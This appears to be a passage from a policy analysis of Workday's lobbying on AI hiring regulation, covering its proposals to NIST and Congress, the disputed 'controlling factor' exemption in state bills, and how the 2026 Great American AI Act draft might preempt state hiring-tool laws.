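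A good program makes it more likely that someone will notice such a gap and have the authority to fix it, which benefits applicants, but it can't replace the figures for a particular tool and employer. The disparate-impact claims in *Mobley v. Workday* depend on how applicants fared, and neither the certificate nor the attestation, as Workday announced them, includes data on that.

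## Proposals to Congress and the White House

Congress ordered NIST to write the AI RMF in the defense act for fiscal year 2021, about eighteen months after Workday had asked NIST for such a framework. Workday says it advocated for the provision. In its August 2021 letter to NIST, Workday (2021) mentioned "extensive legislative efforts and coalition building" and said it was pleased that the framework had bipartisan support. It did not name the legislators it had worked with or describe any wording it had offered them, so the claim is hard to check. The provision was also easy for a company to support because the framework would be voluntary.

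Workday also asked for binding rules. Earlier in 2021 it had published a white paper proposing a regulatory scheme called "Trustworthy by Design", which it summarized for NIST in the same letter. Each company would have to publish a policy describing how it governs AI, and a regulator could penalize it for misrepresentation. Workday thought companies would have a commercial reason to write good policies because customers could compare them. Developers would write an impact assessment for every system they created, estimating each risk and listing the safeguards that reduced it to "an acceptable level". They would also record where their training data came from and take reasonable steps to check whether it could lead to discriminatory results. Deployers would tell people about the AI systems they were dealing with and explain how to challenge a result, for example by appealing to a person.

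A right of appeal could matter a lot to a rejected applicant, but the only penalty in Workday's summary is for misrepresentation. A vendor that published a vague policy and followed it would be unlikely to face a penalty. Vendors would also apparently decide for themselves what level of risk was acceptable.

### The 2023 policy paper

Two years later, Workday set out a fuller set of federal policy proposals in *Towards Trusted Innovation* (2023). *Towards Trusted Innovation* proposed that regulation focus on consequential decisions, defined as those about a person's access to an essential opportunity such as a job, credit, housing or healthcare. Developers and deployers of high-risk tools would have to carry out impact assessments, and each would have duties that matched its role. Lawmakers would not require third-party audits until auditors had common standards. The proposals on role-based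 duties and audits extended arguments that Workday had made to NIST. Workday also wanted federal agencies to adopt the AI RMF and require vendors that sold them high-risk AI tools to use it, much as the National AI Advisory Committee had suggested.

In the most disputed provision, Workday asked lawmakers to distinguish tools that replace human decisions from tools that inform them, and to treat the first kind as riskier. It argued that an automated tool can make decisions faster and in greater numbers than a person can, and without human judgment, while an informed person who uses a tool's output remains in control of the final decision and accountable for it. Workday cited California's AB 331 and New York City's Local Law 144 as models for the distinction. AB 331 is a bill aimed at tools that are the "controlling factor" in a consequential decision. Local Law 144, by Workday's account, focuses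 on tools that overrule or outweigh human decision-making.

According to Workday's summary of the 2021 scheme, developers would explain the level of human oversight to their customers. By 2023, the level of oversight had become a reason for lighter regulation.

Workday took the same position at a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI and the future of work on October 31, 2023. In *Written Testimony of Josh Lannin* (2023), the Workday vice president said the company "strongly supports new regulations" on AI used for consequential decisions, including hiring, promotion and termination. He also testified that Workday's tools enrich human decisions without automating them, "so that a human is always the ultimate decision-maker".

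These statements leave it unclear how much of the regulation would apply to Workday. If a law covers only tools that control a decision, and a person always makes the final decision on Workday's platform, the company could support the law without its hiring products being covered. Lannin says that in its own risk reviews, Workday treats AI tools intended for hiring or promotion as high-risk, even though a person makes the final decision with those tools too.

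### A ranking of 1,000 applicants

Suppose a retailer receives 1,000 applications for one job. An AI tool ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50, interviews six people and hires one. The recruiter is the human in the loop for only those 50 applications. Nobody read the other 950, so the ranking alone determined their outcome. The applicant ranked fifty-first may have scored almost the same as the fiftieth, and a small scoring error would have been enough to keep that application from being read.

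Both of Workday's reasons for regulating automated tools more strictly apply to those 950 rejections. The tool sorted the applications in bulk, and no person evaluated them. The recruiter was hardly "informed" either, knowing only that those applicants ranked below the cutoff.

The employer can reasonably argue that the recruiter chose to stop at 50 and could have read on, and that anyone with 1,000 applications has to shorten the list somehow. Reading the first 50 to arrive would be no fairer. A law with no threshold might also cover a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience. These are good arguments for allowing employers to use such tools and for having some threshold, but they aren't evidence that a person considered the other 950 applications.

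The wording that Workday promoted in the states makes coverage narrower still. By early 2024, according to Recorded Future News' *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, bills in at least six states contained a version of a line from Workday's confidential model bill. It limits the rules to tools "specifically developed and marketed to, or specifically modified to be the controlling factor". Coverage would then depend largely on how the vendor designed and sold the tool. If the vendor had sold the ranking as an aid to recruiters, the retailer's habit of ignoring everyone below fiftieth place might not bring the tool under the law. (Workday told the outlet that it had not lobbied on AI governance in two of the states with similar bills, Illinois and Rhode Island.)

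Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the line "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Critics told Recorded Future News that no company would admit its software was the controlling factor, and that it would be hard to prove it was without independent audits. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out that an employer claiming the exemption would not even have to tell workers it was using AI. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the bills gave workers no right to sue.

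Workday answered that lawmakers should separate decisions that AI controls from those for which an informed person is accountable. It called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and noted that California's attorney general and Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance with the bill it supported there. The critics doubted that such offices had the staff or expertise, and Scherer said that companies assessing themselves have a conflict of interest. Neither side cited evidence of how employers behave under such a threshold. Judged on incentives alone, the critics have the better case, because the company that gains from the exemption would also be the first to decide whether it applies.

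A narrower test, based on whether anyone read an application before the employer rejected it, would fit Workday's reasoning better. The retailer would then owe the 950 unread applicants whatever protections the law gives people subject to automated decisions. That test would not work for developers, because they can't know how far down the list a recruiter will read. Their duties could depend on what the tool is for, which is how Workday sorts its own products.

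### Agents and labor data

Workday has since moved away from a simple division between automated and human decisions. Lannin told the Senate that the company had helped the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, write voluntary best practices for AI in hiring and other workplace assessment. The forum has updated them to cover AI agents, software that carries out a series of tasks with little supervision. Workday's *Putting Trust First*, an undated post online by August 2026, presents the new version as a guide for policymakers as well as employers.

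"Human oversight isn't binary," Workday writes. It says employers should set levels of oversight according to risk, and specify which of an agent's actions need a person's approval and which it may take alone. For example, the retailer's agent might rank applicants and immediately invite the top 50 to interviews, so the recruiter would first see the shortlist in a calendar. Under the new practices, the retailer would have to decide beforehand whether those invitations needed approval. This approach is more realistic than asking whether a person made the final decision. But the practices are voluntary, and in Workday's summary they call for proactive bias testing only "where appropriate".

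Workday has also made a less controversial request of Congress. In his testimony to the subcommittee, Lannin supported regulation of hiring tools, but he recommended modernizing federal labor market data. He wanted more detailed and timely figures on employment patterns and the skills employers need. Such data would help workers choose what to learn. It would also help Workday, which sells software that matches people to jobs by skill.

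Chandler Morse, Workday's chief corporate affairs officer, said on an undated Workday podcast that his team had written a federal "labor data act" and that legislators had introduced parts of it. He said Workday was working with Senators Hickenlooper and Marshall on a bill to help states report labor data. Hickenlooper had chaired the hearing at which Lannin testified. Morse also said that governments around the world had been receptive, and that "our influence has been a little bit stronger than I thought it would be".

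### Comments to the White House

Workday's advice to the executive branch began in 2018, when the government asked for comments on updating its 2016 plan for AI research. Morse's reply for the company appears in *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018), from NITRD, the federal program that coordinates research on computing and networking. Workday wanted the plan to define separate technologies instead of using "AI" for all of them, a request it repeated to NIST the next year. Workday also asked for government-funded basic research that companies could commercialize, tax policies that encourage private research, privacy protection built into AI systems, and education in relevant skills from primary school onward. It accepted that AI could displace some workers in the short term and suggested that the plan consider retraining.

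The letter says AI should avoid unintended bias and "not be constrained by inappropriate regulation". Workday mentioned its support for a federal privacy law but did not propose an AI law or a risk management framework.

In February 2025, the second Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan through OSTP and NITRD. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* (2025) is the official collection of 10,068 responses. Web searches found no response from Workday, though the company may still have submitted one. Workday's published positions can be compared with the plan instead.

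The White House released its AI Action Plan, which is not legally binding, on July 23, 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with about 755 comments from companies, nonprofits and other organizations. Many of these organizations wanted a risk-based regulatory framework that built on the AI RMF, with some protection against high-risk uses. Workday had wanted much the same since 2023, but the plan contains no such rules. It does direct NIST to work on evaluating AI systems and on standards for particular sectors, and it supports worker training. Workday had asked for both standards and training.

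The plan also calls for NIST to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". That list does not include bias testing, so an employer could still use a revised framework to compare how older and younger applicants rank, though the change might make some companies less willing to describe such testing as a matter of fairness.

The plan does not address workplace discrimination, according to lawyers cited in Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025). Workday, however, said in its 2023 paper that existing anti-discrimination laws may already apply to AI and should guide any new rules. Those laws remain in force regardless of the plan, as *Mobley* shows.

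### Workday and preemption

In 2025 the administration and its allies in Congress also tried to stop states from regulating AI. Their first attempt, a provision in a budget bill, would have restricted state laws on AI models and automated decision systems, which could have included many laws on hiring tools. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws. National Law Review's *Whose Rules Govern the Algorithmic Boss?* (2026) reported that laws on AI in employment had taken effect, or soon would, in Illinois, Texas and Colorado.

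Workday's position on preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, is unclear. Morse told Bordelon (2024), in *5 questions for Workday's Chandler Morse*, that he was "bullish about the outcome of AI policy at the state level" and saw "a real shot" at the states settling on one model. He complained that Congress was prepared to think about AI for a few years while the technology moved on. Workday's model bill was a way to get uniform rules without waiting for Congress.

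By 2026 Workday was warning in *Putting Trust First* that "fragmented rules slow innovation", which could be an argument for preemption or for states passing matching laws. Workday's policy priorities page, *Driving public policy that fuels trusted innovation*, does not mention preemption, and a web search found no company statement on it. Lobbying disclosures might not settle the matter either, because companies must report which issues they lobbied on and how much they spent, but not which side they took.

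### Would the 2026 draft reach hiring laws?

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In return, it would impose federal safety duties on developers of the most powerful models, including audits by licensed outside firms. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that these duties start with models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, far more than ranking resumes requires. But the preemption clause has no such minimum and applies to "any" AI model.

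The sponsors say they want to leave workplace law unchanged. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says the draft would preserve state laws on deploying and using AI, as well as general civil rights and labor laws. The age discrimination claims in *Mobley* rest on federal law, which the draft's preemption clause would not affect. The California claims rest largely on employment law that applies whether or not AI is used.

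It is harder to tell whether the draft would preempt laws written specifically for hiring tools. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer and researcher Charlie Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that California could not get around a federal ban on state slaughterhouse rules by forbidding the sale of the meat instead. By the same logic, the draft might preempt a law that a company can obey only by changing how it trains a model, even if the law is written as a rule about use. Bullock thinks the draft would "almost certainly" preempt Colorado's SB 189, which regulates automated tools used in decisions about people.

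*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, argues that he overlooks the word "model". The draft defines an AI model as a set of numerical parameters learned from data. An employment-screening product is a system built around one or more models, and states mostly regulate such systems. Colorado's law applies to companies that build automated decision tools, most of which don't train models, so on this reading most of the law would stay in force. The reply concedes that some of these companies may be model developers that the draft would protect.

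Workday could be one of them, because at least some of its AI hiring features involve model training. A state might require the retailer to tell applicants about the ranking and to test each year whether older applicants rank lower. Both duties concern how the tool is used, so the draft probably wouldn't preempt them. A rule requiring the vendor to describe the ranking model's training data would resemble California's AB 2013, which Trahan's office lists among the laws the draft would preempt. It is less clear whether the draft would preempt a rule requiring the vendor to test the tool for bias before selling it. The state might be able to keep that rule if it concerned the finished product, but not if a court saw it as a rule about evaluating the model before release.

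The draft would therefore leave most state duties on employers in place, while some duties on vendors would be at risk. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that this is backwards, because only developers can retrain a biased model and their records hold the evidence of how it became biased. ARI overstates the point for hiring, since an employer can compare results across groups, change the cutoff or switch the tool off, but it is right that an employer can't repair the model.

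Workday itself proposed some of the duties at risk. Its 2021 proposal would have required developers to document their training data and look for bias in their models. Under the draft, a state that wrote those duties into an AI law might be unable to enforce them, and the draft has no equivalent federal duties for hiring tools. It does include a pilot program for statistics on how workers move between jobs, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Those statistics would be close to the better labor data that Workday has sought.

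Obernolte and Trahan wanted comments on the draft before they introduced a bill. On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes it as setting national standards for the transparency, auditing and risk assessment of the most advanced models. Those standards would do little for job applicants whose resumes are never read by a person.
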